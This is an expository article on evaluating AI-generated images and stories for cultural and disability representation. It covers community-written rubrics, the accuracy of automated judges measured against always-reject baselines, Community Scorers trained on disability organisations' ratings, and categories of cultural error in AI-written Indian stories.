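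GPT-4o's guide-cane rubric required a red band near the bottom, so a plain white cane would fail, and it did not specify a straight handle. Its drum rubric left out the black circle in the middle of each head, which gives the instrument its tone. It also allowed minimal carvings, while the participants' rubric rules out intricate designs. Its racing-boat rubric called for decorations such as colorful flags or cloth, whereas the participants' rubric specifies a plain wooden bow.

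This comparison covers only one rubric per object from a model released in 2024, and the people who judged the AI rubrics had helped write the alternative. A newer model may well know that notetakers don't need screens, but there is more recent evidence of a general weakness. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI judges 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about subjects such as coding and science, and asked which answer was better. The judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with rubrics written by human experts than with their own, and more computation did not close the gap. They were good at checking explicit requirements but bad at working out unstated ones, such as the need for rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The benchmark does not test culture, but much of what the workshop participants contributed was this kind of unstated requirement.

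Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers show an AI-written rubric to a few community members as a quick check, and hold a workshop if they correct a great deal. This would save time on objects like the saree. But people reading a draft may correct what is there and overlook what is missing, such as the black circle on the drum. Asking them to list what they consider essential before they see the draft would reduce that risk.

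### The braille keyboard

Real notetakers have either a QWERTY keyboard or a braille keyboard, which has three or four keys on each side of a space bar, so a picture of either is accurate. The blind participants nevertheless consistently preferred pictures with braille keyboards, which emphasize touch and support their case for more public spending on accessible technology. Communities therefore contribute preferences as well as knowledge. Facts about notetakers can't establish which kind blind people want the public to see, so evaluators have to ask them.

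The rubric omits the preference and accepts either keyboard, so a generator could draw a QWERTY keyboard every time without lowering its score. Yes/no criteria for single images don't express this kind of preference well, because requiring a braille keyboard would fail accurate pictures of other devices. It would be better to set a criterion for a batch of images, such as "most notetakers should have braille keyboards", and report it separately from accuracy.

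### Checking the rubrics against the workshops

To test the rubrics, the researchers applied them to the 84 workshop images and compared the results with the participants' majority verdicts. The results matched the verdicts for 81% to 90% of the images, depending on the object. Participants disagreed with one another on a third of the images.

Johnson and colleagues point out a serious flaw in the test, which is that it used the same judgments that had produced the rubrics. The high match therefore mainly indicates that the researchers lost little when they turned conversation into a checklist.

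For the drum, even that is doubtful. Participants accepted two of the 16 drum pictures, and the rubric accepted none. They agreed on 14 pictures, or 88%, but any rule that rejected every picture would agree with participants equally often. For the boat, participants accepted four pictures and the rubric accepted one. This difference may be partly because the researchers counted "needs improvement" as acceptance.

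None of the 50 new boat pictures passed, and 49 of them failed the criterion for the stern, which must be a straight, pointed tip angled slightly upward. Since participants had accepted three boats that the rubric rejected, this result may reflect an overly strict rubric as well as poorly drawn boats.

Some images may also have failed because they followed their prompts. For the Indian objects, three of the generators used long descriptions written by another image generator, DALL·E 3. The published example for the boat includes "intricate carvings", and the one for the board game specifies colorful seeds or shells, although participants wanted cowrie shells or tamarind seeds.

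### The judge and constant rejection

GPT-4o also served as the automated judge. It received each image with the rubric and marked every criterion as met or not. The researchers repeated this five times per image and averaged the results. For each object, they compared the judge's verdicts with those of the researcher who had run the workshops on that object and written the rubric. The judge's verdicts matched the researcher's on 78% to 88% of the 50 images of each object.

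These figures are less impressive than they sound, because most of the images were bad and a judge can often agree with a strict person just by rejecting images. The researcher passed only 9 of the 50 Pallanguzhi boards. The judge passed about two of those nine and about four of the other 41, so it agreed with the researcher on about 39 of the 50 boards, or 78%. A judge that rejected every board would have agreed on all 41 bad ones and scored 82%.

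The table extends the comparison to all six objects. The last column, calculated from the same results, shows how often the researcher passed an image that the judge had passed.

| Object | Good images out of 50 | Judge's agreement | Agreement if all rejected | Judge's passes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 20 | 84% | 60% | about 77% |
| Braille notetaker | 4 | 82% | 92% | about 25% |
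| Pallanguzhi | 9 | 78% | 82% | about 33% |
| Mridangam | 5 | 84% | 90% | about 36% |
| Kasavu saree | 6 | 88% | 88% | about 50% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0 | 83% | 100% | 0% |

The judge beats a rule that rejects every image only for the guide cane. It may still be useful for other objects, because that rule never finds a good image. For the saree, the judge passed 87% of the good images and rejected 88% of the bad ones. But if a service showed users every notetaker image the judge passed, three out of four would be wrong. Some of these figures are very rough, since there were only four good notetaker images.

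Whether a judge would score higher by passing every image or by rejecting every image depends on how many are good. Nine of GPT Image-1's ten canes were good, so a judge that passed all ten would score 90%. As generators improve, the risk shifts from judges that reject too much to judges that approve everything. An evaluator can guard against both by reporting how many images were good, what share of the good ones the judge passed, and what share of the bad ones it rejected.

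The researchers also had a colleague who had not worked with the participants apply each rubric. For five of the objects, the colleague agreed with the rubric's author on 88% to 100% of the images. For the guide cane, they agreed on only 64%, less often than the automated judge and the author did, which suggests that the rubric's wording contributed to the errors. On the notetaker, the colleague's 88% agreement was below the 92% achieved by rejecting every image, a method that is hard to beat when nearly every image is bad.

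### Which criteria the judge gets wrong

The six rubrics contain 48 criteria. The judge agreed with the researcher more than 80% of the time on 44% of the criteria, and less than half the time on five of them. It agreed most often on features that stand out, such as whether a cane has any white on it (98%). It did badly on shape and arrangement, including the boat's stern (43%) and the straps on the drum (39%), and on materials that are hard for anybody to identify in a picture, such as whether a drumhead is animal skin (46%).

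Among the criteria for depicting blind people, the judge did worst on braille. Readable braille has cells with two columns and three or four rows of dots. The researcher found valid braille in 5 of the 50 notetaker images, while the judge found it in about 33, and they agreed 39% of the time. The judge could easily accept an image with dots that a braille reader would recognize as meaningless.

On some criteria, the judge passed images almost regardless of what they showed. It passed nearly every Pallanguzhi board for having large enough pits, including all the boards that the researcher failed. Its 84% agreement with the researcher on that criterion therefore reflects only the share of boards that the researcher passed.

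The judge's trouble with good Pallanguzhi boards comes largely from the criterion for tokens. Nine boards had the right tokens, cowrie shells or tamarind seeds, and the same nine passed overall. The judge marked their tokens as right only 27% of the time. A developer could not tell from the overall 78% where to start, but the scores for each criterion show that the judge's scoring of tokens should be fixed first.

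### What to repair

A criterion probably needs to be stricter or more specific if the judge passes bad images, and it may need clarifying or relaxing if the judge fails good ones. When the two researchers compared notes, they found that many of their disagreements came from the wording. The colleague had read "sections that are a white color" as at least two sections, while the author meant that any white would do. Changing the wording to "at least one white section" would remove the ambiguity.

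Other criteria relied on what the author remembered from the workshops. One was that the saree must not have "heavy embellishments", and the two researchers agreed on this for only 58% of the images. The author knew that a woven pattern in the gold border was fine but extra decoration on the body of the saree was not. The colleague, who had not attended, thought no embellishment was allowed. An automated judge won't have the workshop context either, so the rubric should state the distinction and, if possible, include borderline example images.

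It may be impossible to tell from a picture whether a drum is jackwood or a saree is cotton. An evaluator can replace such a criterion with a visible sign of the material or drop it. Either change may alter what the community asked for, so its members should approve it. Suppose engineers replaced "valid braille" with "rows of raised dots", roughly the wording in GPT-4o's own rubric. The judge would probably agree with human raters more often, but braille that nobody can read would pass. Johnson and colleagues did not carry out a second round of this kind, and they describe refining the criteria as the next step. Evaluators should also test any revised rubric on new images, because results on the images that guided the revision will make it look better than it is.

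### Newer judges

GPT-4o is several generations old, and the study did not try to get the best performance out of it. Newer judges seem to have some of the same problems, especially leniency. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate 626 images of food, clothing and buildings from the United States and China. Five American and five Chinese raters scored the same images from 1 to 5. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2. The Americans' joint rating was 2 or lower on 213 images, but the models rated only 10% to 24% of those images that low. Telling a model to answer as an American raised this to 27% at most, and showing it sample ratings did not correct the problem.

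A lenient judge's ratings will appear to match the preferences of whichever group is easier to please. Here, that was the Chinese raters, so the models' ratings seemed to reflect Chinese tastes, particularly on Chinese food and fashion. The study had only ten raters and deliberately included images that would divide them, so the effect may differ in size on ordinary images. Lee and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

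High accuracy can hide the same weakness in judges of text. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers from four countries confirmed cultural and language errors in 1,050 AI-written answers. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of the sentences correctly but caught only 24% of those with errors. The paper's figures imply that about 18% of the sentences had errors, so a judge that approved every sentence would have scored about 82%. The judges were worst at detecting missing cultural context, and none of the six best caught more than about a third of such cases. Giving one model definitions and examples of each kind of error helped only a little. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) advises treating a judge's language skill and cultural knowledge as separate abilities, since it may have one without the other.

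Developers sometimes use several automated judges and trust them when they agree. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) shows that such judges can agree with one another more than they agree with people. People and three AI judges compared 60 pairs of images for how strongly they expressed a value. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.55 among the judges, but only 0.30 between the best judge and the human majority, and 0.12 to 0.14 for the other two. The majority of people rated half the pairs about equal, while the majority of judges did so for only five. The paper's automated method scored much higher, 0.65, when it only had to decide whether a value was present, which gives some support for using yes/no criteria instead of finer scales.

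Small models need particular care as judges. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) asked a judge with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to choose the best of three or four images for each of 300 cultural prompts. People had rated the images from 0 to 1. The judge's choices averaged 0.77, compared with 0.73 for random choice and 0.93 for the best available images. It picked the first image 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance. A model twice the size had almost no such bias. Ignoring choices that changed when the images were reordered helped the smaller judge but mostly discarded good decisions by the larger one, so developers have to repeat their tests whenever they change the judge. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, another small model's scores barely correlated with community ratings until the researchers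 trained it on such ratings.

### When to keep human raters

The judge's results on each criterion are a good basis for deciding which criteria it should check and which people should. The judge can check whether a cane has any white on it, but people should check criteria on which it does no better than giving the same answer every time, such as whether the braille is valid. *ImagenWorld* (2026) supports a similar division for images in general. An AI judge's ratings of whether an image fit its prompt tracked human ratings about as closely as human raters tracked one another, but the judge was too lenient about defects such as unreadable text.

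The human raters also need to understand the criteria. The disagreement over the saree shows that a careful person with only the written rubric can misapply it, so raters should come from the community or receive a guide with examples. Matters of preference, such as which keyboard the public should see, should be discussed with the community rather than rated.

A judge can also reduce people's work. Because one failed criterion is enough to reject an image, the judge can screen all the images first, and people can check only those it passes. The judge passed about ten of the 50 images of notetakers. A person checking those ten would discard seven or eight and keep two or three good ones, but the judge would already have rejected one or two other good ones. That loss is acceptable for a service that needs a few correct pictures. A developer measuring how often its generator draws a correct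 notetaker should also have people score a random sample of the rejected images, or it will underestimate that rate.

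## Train a scorer on examples a community has chosen

A written rubric works well for features that a rater can mark yes or no, such as whether a cane has any white on it. It works less well for a whole scene. A picture of a blind student may include a correct braille device but show her sitting apart from everyone else, when her community would rather see her studying with sighted classmates. That wish is an example of preferred representation, which is how a community wants to be portrayed, beyond avoiding errors. A community can express such wishes by choosing photographs it likes, explaining the choices and rating AI-generated images. Developers can then train a model to predict the ratings.

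Researchers at Microsoft tried this with three disability organizations. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes how each organization built a Community Library of about 400 photographs. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* tests the Community Scorers, which are models the researchers trained on each organization's ratings.

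### Agreeing on themes

Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa works with more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments in Kenya. The Short Stature Society of Kenya has over 600 members, and Little People of America, for people with dwarfism and their families, has more than 7,500. Each organization signed a contract that paid for its time. One person from each volunteered as project lead and spent three days a week on the work for three months.

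In early trials with colleagues, the researchers found that people who were asked about a community's values gave abstract answers, such as "independence", and could not say how that would look in a picture. They therefore built a web tool, the Community Library Creator, that starts with pictures. It takes the lead through three steps:

1. On a Pinboard, the lead collects about ten photographs and explains why each is a good representation and what outsiders should learn from it.
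2. In a Magazine, the lead picks a cover and fills five feature pages, each with one main picture and three supporting ones. The limited space makes the lead choose the most important themes, and the supporting pictures show how much each theme can vary.
3. In the outreach step, the lead takes the themes to members, with planning questions from the researchers, and revises them.

Thinking about a magazine's readers changed some choices. The American lead recropped a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on a stage to include the audience, who were also members, so that it would look less like people being exploited for entertainment.

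All three organizations chose work as a theme, but they wanted different pictures of it. Little People of America wanted ordinary jobs, including remote work. The Short Stature Society wanted leaders, such as a politician, alongside bartenders and tea pickers. The lead for people with vision impairments wanted to show how many jobs are open to them, and chose a blind DJ and a photographer with a vision impairment. A single criterion such as "show disabled people at work" would not capture these differences.

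The outreach also exposed a disagreement over pictures of rural life. At a workshop for sixteen people with vision impairments, all living in Nairobi, some feared that such pictures would reinforce stereotypes, but they also worried about leaving rural members out. The lead proposed asking rural members and seeking a compromise. He had assumed that people with vision impairments did not farm, but he met many who did on his visits and added farming to the library. He would probably not have learned this from the Nairobi workshop alone.

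The organizations consulted their members to very different extents. The Short Stature Society heard from 57 people, mostly in individual interviews. Little People of America discussed its themes with board members and committee chairs, so there is less evidence that its library reflects what ordinary members want, although many of them donated photographs.

### What the library contains

The researchers suggested five themes, each with four sub-themes of about 20 photographs. Roughly equal numbers keep a common subject from dominating a model trained on the library. Little People of America chose three themes instead of five. The library for people with vision impairments has only 13 photographs of farming and seven of the digital economy, because suitable pictures were hard to find. Some subjects also need more photographs than others, since a few can cover graduations but not the whole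 range of jobs.

Each photograph carries three kinds of information:

- The lead's reason for choosing it. For a photograph of a shop owner with a vision impairment and her sighted assistant, the lead wrote about her independence and her system for arranging products so that she can remember where they are.
- A prompt that an image generator could use to make a similar picture. GPT-4o drafts it from the photograph and the reason, and the lead corrects it.
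- Up to five labeled boxes around important people, animals or objects. Leads at first labeled irrelevant things such as wall clocks, so the researchers narrowed the instructions to what matters to the community. Some omissions remained, such as a footstool labeled in one photograph and not in another.

Leads also chose the words for their own community, so the Kenyan library uses the term "people of short stature" and the American one uses "people with dwarfism".

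The 400 photographs in Little People of America's library can't cover everyone. *LPA-In-AI*, the description that accompanies the library, warns that there are more than 400 known types of skeletal dysplasia, the group of conditions that cause dwarfism. Even if the photographs were spread evenly, there would be less than one per type.

Other groups have since used the tool, though Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* says that it is still limited to selected organizations. *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly* (Zerfass, 2026) reports that people with amputations published two photo libraries in July 2026, one for upper and one for lower limbs. More than 60 people contributed. Ottobock, a prosthesis manufacturer, backed the project and says that the people affected make the decisions. But the company has a commercial interest in pictures of people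 wearing prostheses, which some amputees do not use. Its publicity campaign shows amputees climbing Everest and winning medals, while Thieme and colleagues list the disabled superhero among the stereotypes that media have long repeated. Anyone who trains a scorer on these libraries should check how many photographs show people without prostheses and how many show everyday life.

### From photographs to ratings

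The researchers did not train the scorer directly on the photographs. For each community, they randomly chose five prompts from each of about 20 sub-themes and gave these 100 prompts to three image generators: GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The lead rated the 300 or so images from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), with optional comments.

The researchers had considered asking which of two images was better, the method behind most models of human preference, but leads found many kinds of comparison difficult. For example, they thought an image that showed an adult with dwarfism as a child was as poor as one that left out the dwarfism. They also struggled to score representation separately from image quality, so the researchers settled on one overall rating.

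An overall rating lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The lead for people with vision impairments would rate a picture highly if it respectfully showed a learner with both hands on a braille device in an inclusive Kenyan classroom, even if the device was drawn imperfectly. The same picture would fail a rubric that requires every criterion to be met. That stricter rule makes sense for a catalog of braille devices, while an overall rating makes sense for a poster about education.

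Details can also lower a picture's rating. The Short Stature Society's lead gave a low rating to a classroom scene in which the person of short stature looked like a child in uniform. She also noticed that the stepping stool would be easy to fall from. The kind her community uses folds and has a second step. The scorer receives only her rating, not her reasons, so it can't directly learn whether the stool or the childlike body lowered it. A developer who sees a score of 2 can't tell either, whereas a rubric shows which criterion the picture failed.

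### The scoring model

Each Community Scorer is a version of Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model with 4.6 billion parameters that accepts both images and text. It receives a short description of the community, an image *x* and the prompt *p* that produced it, and returns a whole number:

*s* = φ(*x*, *p*), where *s* is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

Here φ stands for the trained model. The researchers used 70% of each lead's ratings to train it and the other 30% to choose the best version. For a model that writes its answer as text, the standard training objective is to make the correct answer more probable. If *rⱼ* is the lead's rating of image *j* and there are *N* images, training reduces

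*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log P(*rⱼ* | *xⱼ*, *pⱼ*)

An image adds little to this total if the model assigns a high probability to the lead's rating. It adds 0.22 at a probability of 80%, compared with 2.30 at 10%. The formula ignores how far a wrong rating is from the lead's, so if the lead gave a 5, a 4 counts as much as a 1. The researchers partly corrected for this by choosing the version with the highest weighted kappa, a measure that penalizes large errors more than small ones.

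Training took between 1 hour 50 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, so building a Community Scorer mostly takes the community's time.

### Two measures of agreement

Kendall's tau measures whether two sets of scores put images in the same order. Suppose the lead rates four pictures of guide-cane users 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the scorer gives them 4, 5, 2 and 1. Four pictures make six pairs. The lead and the scorer agree on which picture is better in five pairs and disagree in one, so

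τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If no pictures tie, a tau of 0.50 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs, and a tau of 0.22 means they agree on 61%. Ties are common on a five-point scale, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

Quadratic weighted kappa also considers the size of the differences. It squares the gap between the two ratings of each picture and compares the average with what chance would produce:

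κ = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

In the example, the gaps are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares average 0.5. If every rating from the lead is paired with every rating from the scorer, the squared gaps average 5, which is the value expected by chance. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9, which is higher than tau because the one mistake was small.

A lenient scorer can have the opposite result. If the lead gives three pictures 1, 2 and 3 and the scorer gives them 3, 4 and 5, the order matches exactly, so tau is 1, but kappa is only 0.25. A service that shows every picture with a score of 3 or more would show all three, including two that the lead thought bad. *Whose Values Are Generated?* points out that kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates.

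### Results for the three communities

For the main test, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts per community, such as "A blind person cooking", and had the same leads rate 90 to 120 new images. The table shows each measure's tau with the lead's ratings.

| Measure | Vision impairments, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
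| VQ2 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore, which compares an image with its prompt, was almost unrelated to what the leads wanted. HPSv2, an earlier version of the general preference model HPSv3, did little better. VQ2 generates and answers questions about the image. CAIRE looks up cultural information and was designed to judge cultural relevance, but it came close to the Community Scorer only for people with vision impairments. LLaVAScore, which uses a multimodal model to rate how well an image fits its prompt, was the best existing measure overall.

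The Community Scorers had the highest tau in all three communities. Their lead over the untrained model is statistically significant in each, even after a correction for making three comparisons, so training on the ratings made a real difference. Their leads over LLaVAScore were 0.07, 0.15 and 0.16, none of them significant after the correction. The American result came closest, with a p-value of 0.03 against a threshold of about 0.017. A larger test might well confirm an advantage for the two communities of people with dwarfism, but the evidence of an advantage for people with vision impairments is weak.

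The untrained model is also a weak baseline. It rated almost every image 4 or 5, so its scores could hardly reflect anybody's preferences. A harder test would compare the trained scorer with a large current model that is given the community's themes and reasons in writing. If that model did as well, a community could skip the 300 ratings.

On weighted kappa, the Community Scorers reached 0.24 for people with vision impairments, 0.46 for the Short Stature Society and 0.44 for Little People of America. The two scorers for people with dwarfism therefore did about equally well on kappa, but the Little People of America scorer did clearly better on tau. The scorer for people with vision impairments was the least accurate on both measures. *Measuring Preferred Representation* describes preferences in that community as more varied and complex, which may be part of the reason.

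Training on many raters from each country has produced a similar tau. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* trained a model of similar size on the judgments of raters in ten countries and reached a tau of 0.37. The two projects used different images, so their results are only roughly comparable. The ten-country project also dropped about 9% of its image pairs because the human scores were too close, which made its task easier.

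### Filtering images before people see them

An image service could use a Community Scorer to hide poor images without changing the image generator. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the test images that the scorer rated 4 or 5. They then counted how many of the images the lead had rated poor (1 or 2) passed this filter, and how many of those the lead had rated good (4 or 5) did.

The untrained model kept 95% to 100% of the images, whatever their quality. The Community Scorers kept between 20% and 50% of the poor images, depending on the community, and between 69% and 90% of the good ones. If a generator produced 100 good and 100 poor images, users would see 90 good and 20 poor ones (18% poor) at the favorable end of both ranges, and 69 good and 50 poor ones (42% poor) at the unfavorable end.

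The reduction in poor images was significant for every community, though only just for the Short Stature Society. The other two communities also lost a significant number of good images. That loss matters little to a service that can generate more pictures, unless the rejected ones have something in common, such as a rural setting. The filter would then hide that part of the community's life.

The untrained model rejected almost nothing, so the experiment shows that a Community Scorer is much better than no filter. It does not show that the scorer is better than a filter based on LLaVAScore, which would take less work because it needs no ratings from the community.

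### One person's ratings

The same lead rated the training and test images, so the results measure how well each scorer predicts one person's ratings. Even a lead with a mandate from the members may have personal tastes. The Short Stature Society's lead rated one sporting picture "good" instead of "very good" because the athlete, shown with a trophy and medal, wore a casual T-shirt. Other members might not care about the shirt, but the scorer can't separate the lead's taste from the community's wishes. A simple check would be to have 20 other members rate the test images and see whether the scorer predicts their ratings as well as it predicts the lead's.

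Leads are not fully consistent, either. The researchers tested this only for people with vision impairments, whose lead rated some of the images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. Most ratings that changed moved by one point, and the lead often lowered a rating after noticing a detail, such as a blindfold or a wrongly used cane. The researchers think the lead's judgment had become more refined. If so, the first round contained mistakes that the scorer may have learned, and asking leads to review their early ratings before training would be worthwhile.

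The scorer's kappa for this community was 0.24, less than half the lead's agreement with himself across two rounds (0.54). That second figure is a useful benchmark but not a strict ceiling, because a scorer that captured the lead's settled opinion without his slips could agree with either round better than the two rounds agree with each other.

The scorer's agreement with the leads rose steadily as the researchers added training ratings. They emphasize that even a small number of ratings greatly improved on the untrained model. But that model's scores were nearly unrelated to the leads', so a scorer can improve greatly and still be too inaccurate to use. A small organization that can collect only 50 ratings should test its scorer on new images before relying on it.

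### Cleaned images and familiar prompts

Before the leads saw any images, disability experts removed those they considered clearly offensive. These included sexual or violent images, malformed bodies, images with no sign of the disability, and demeaning additions such as pointed ears on a person with dwarfism. The researchers ran a prompt up to ten times to get an acceptable picture. The screening spared the leads unpleasant work, but it also meant the scorers were trained on few of the generators' worst failures. In ordinary use nobody removes those images first, and a scorer trained on few images with pointed ears might give them a 4. The filtering results have the same limitation because they also come from screened images. Developers could add the removed images to the training set with a rating of 1, without showing them to the leads.

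The test prompts were new, but the researchers kept them close to the libraries' themes to see whether the scorers could judge what the communities had called important, rather than handle unfamiliar subjects. Some prompts resemble what an ordinary user might type. One asks for "a blind person with a walking stick", mistaking a guide cane for a walking stick, which guide-cane users complain about. The results are good evidence for pictures of school, work and family life, but weaker evidence for subjects that no library includes.

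The test images also came from the same three generators as the training images. A newer generator will make different mistakes, which a scorer trained on older images may miss. The lead would need to rate a new batch of images whenever a service changes its generator.

A Community Scorer also judges one picture at a time. If it gives its highest scores to blind professionals in offices, a service that shows only the top pictures could show nothing else, even though the library includes farmers and parents. *Measuring Preferred Representation* recommends measuring diversity and safety separately. The library's themes would be a convenient way to measure diversity. A developer could count how many of the pictures that pass the filter belong to each theme and ask the community whether the mix is right.

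## Evaluate stories and advice written by AI

Evaluators can see a whole picture at once, but a thousand-word story can contain an error in any sentence. It may use the wrong word for an aunt or put a ritual on the wrong day, and the language may be poor. One advantage of text is that readers can mark the exact phrase they object to and explain why.

In two studies from CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction, people in India evaluated AI-written text. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) examined how stories depict Indian communities. Hamna and colleagues built Samiksha, a benchmark of health questions, to examine whether a chatbot's advice suits the person asking.

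### Seven kinds of misrepresentation

Bhagat and colleagues began with 24 people from one academic institution in India. Nine met in three focus groups, and 15 worked individually with a researcher present. They read English stories that GPT-4 had written about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in places they knew, marked whatever seemed wrong and explained why. The researchers sorted the comments into seven categories.

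| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A custom, object or belief | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken, which would offend worshippers |
| Unlikely scenario | An event is possible but very improbable there | All of Pune is excited about one couple's wedding |
| Cliché | The details are the ones outsiders expect | A South Indian man wakes to the smell of filter coffee |
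| Oversimplification | A general term replaces a local one | Decorative art at a Kolkata wedding is "rangoli" instead of "alpana" |
| Factual error | A fact that anyone can look up | A boy rides a camel into a desert at the edge of Jodhpur, where there is none |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | Spelling, grammar or choice of words | An aunt is "Phuphaji", which means the husband of a father's sister |
| Logical error | The story contradicts itself or makes no sense | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas |

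Clichés are details too typical of a place, such as filter coffee in South India, whereas oversimplifications are too vague, such as "Kolkata fish curry," which nobody there would name as a dish. A developer who trains a model to avoid clichés could therefore end up with vaguer stories. Participants wanted details a local writer would choose, and one said of the clichéd stories, "I would say the writer is not from India."

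The list has no category for omission, which was one of the five dimensions in the South Asian image workshops. This may be partly because the method only lets readers mark words that are there. For example, if a story about a blind commuter never mentions her guide cane, readers have no way to mark its absence.

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to evaluate 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, then held three focus groups with each community. Some stories had no obvious mistakes but had few cultural details. An AmaXhosa participant from South Africa called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Participants also objected to details that seemed forced, such as a single Kikuyu name in a story whose other details came from elsewhere.

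The Indian categories came from a narrow group. The 24 participants had an average age of about 24, and 17 were men. Older people or farmers might have noticed other problems. But Ochieng and colleagues' participants independently reported stereotypes, mistaken customs and the wrong variety of a language, so at least those complaints are not unique to young Indian academics. Bhagat and colleagues also gave the annotators in their next stage an "Other" option. Anyone who adopts the seven categories should first read the comments left under that option, since they are the most likely place to find a missing category.

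### Errors in 540 stories

For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. Six models wrote stories set in each annotator's own area, using prompts such as a tourist's visit to a local family or a young person torn between tradition and a personal wish. Each annotator read five stories in a mix of English and their own language, with 13 Indian languages covered in all. The annotators marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.4 per story, and 88% of the stories contained at least one marked passage.

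A single misspelling or accurate cliché was enough for a story to count toward the 88%, so that figure is not the share of stories that got a culture wrong. Each story also had only one reader, whom the researchers had asked to report anything that seemed out of place. Some of the objections are debatable, such as a complaint that a family served dosas at lunch when people traditionally eat them at breakfast. AI wrote all 540 stories, so the study can't show how many passages the same readers would have marked in a story by an Indian author.

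The prompts may also have raised the number. Most ask for a display of culture, such as a festival or a wedding, which gives a model many chances to make mistakes. A bedtime story about a lost goat might contain fewer errors.

Comparisons within the study are more informative because the same weaknesses affect every group of stories. Compared with English stories, those in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more marked passages, and those in nine languages with less text available for training, such as Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many. Linguistic errors accounted for most of the increase. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to stories in those languages mentioning fewer dishes, garments, rituals and other culturally specific items, which left less to get wrong.

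Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people typically had one more marked passage than stories set in cities of over a million. The difference is small but statistically clear. Cultural and factual errors increased most, while logical errors showed no consistent pattern. One would expect this if the models had been trained on less text about small towns.

Ranking models by their number of errors can also put the wrong one first. Llama 3.3 had the fewest marked passages (see the table), but its stories were the least specific.

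| Model | Marked passages per story | Cultural items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Readers' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 3.5 | 46 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 | 74 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 76 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 6.5 | 62 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya | 7.8 | 70 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Readers rated how relatable they found the stories. Gemini's stories had slightly more marked passages than Llama's but nearly twice as many cultural items, and readers clearly preferred Gemini's. Across all the stories, the correlation between the number of marked passages and the rating was only −0.27, so readers evidently cared about more than mistakes.

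All six models are old by now, and newer ones may well make fewer errors. But any model can still lower its error count by writing blandly, so an evaluator should report the amount of cultural content alongside the errors. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of a detail could ask the user about it or offer several versions, which would avoid both errors and blandness.

### Do the models lack the knowledge?

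A model might put the wrong dish in a wedding scene because it lacks information about the custom or because it fails to use the information it has. To find out which, Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into a quiz. For example, an annotator from Odisha objected to pakhala, a dish of fermented rice, at a wedding feast. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to turn the objection into a question about which of three Odia dishes people do not typically serve at weddings. After 61 people checked and corrected the draft questions, the quiz had 568 questions in English and 1,115 in Indian languages.

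On average, the six models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. Bhagat and colleagues infer that most of the misrepresentations come from a failure to apply knowledge rather than a lack of it.

The paper's best evidence is that, on average, models did almost as well on questions made from their own errors as on the rest of the quiz. Averages calculated from the paper's results for each model were about 76% in English and 60% in Indian languages for both sets of questions. If ignorance had caused most of the errors, the models should have done much worse on the questions made from them.

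Lucky guesses can't explain this, because blind guessing would score only about 17% on the English quiz even if every multiple-choice question had just three options. A more serious objection is that the questions give hints. Asking a model which dish doesn't belong at a wedding reveals that one of them doesn't, but a model writing a story gets no such hint. Some questions also test skills other than cultural knowledge, such as telling which of two sentences contains a cliché. And the quiz has 1,683 questions for 2,925 marked passages, so it leaves out many errors.

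The inference is therefore fairly strong for English but weaker for Indian languages, where the models got two in five questions wrong and may have lacked the knowledge, the language skills or both. It probably fails for Aya, which answered only 37% of the Indian-language questions made from its own errors.

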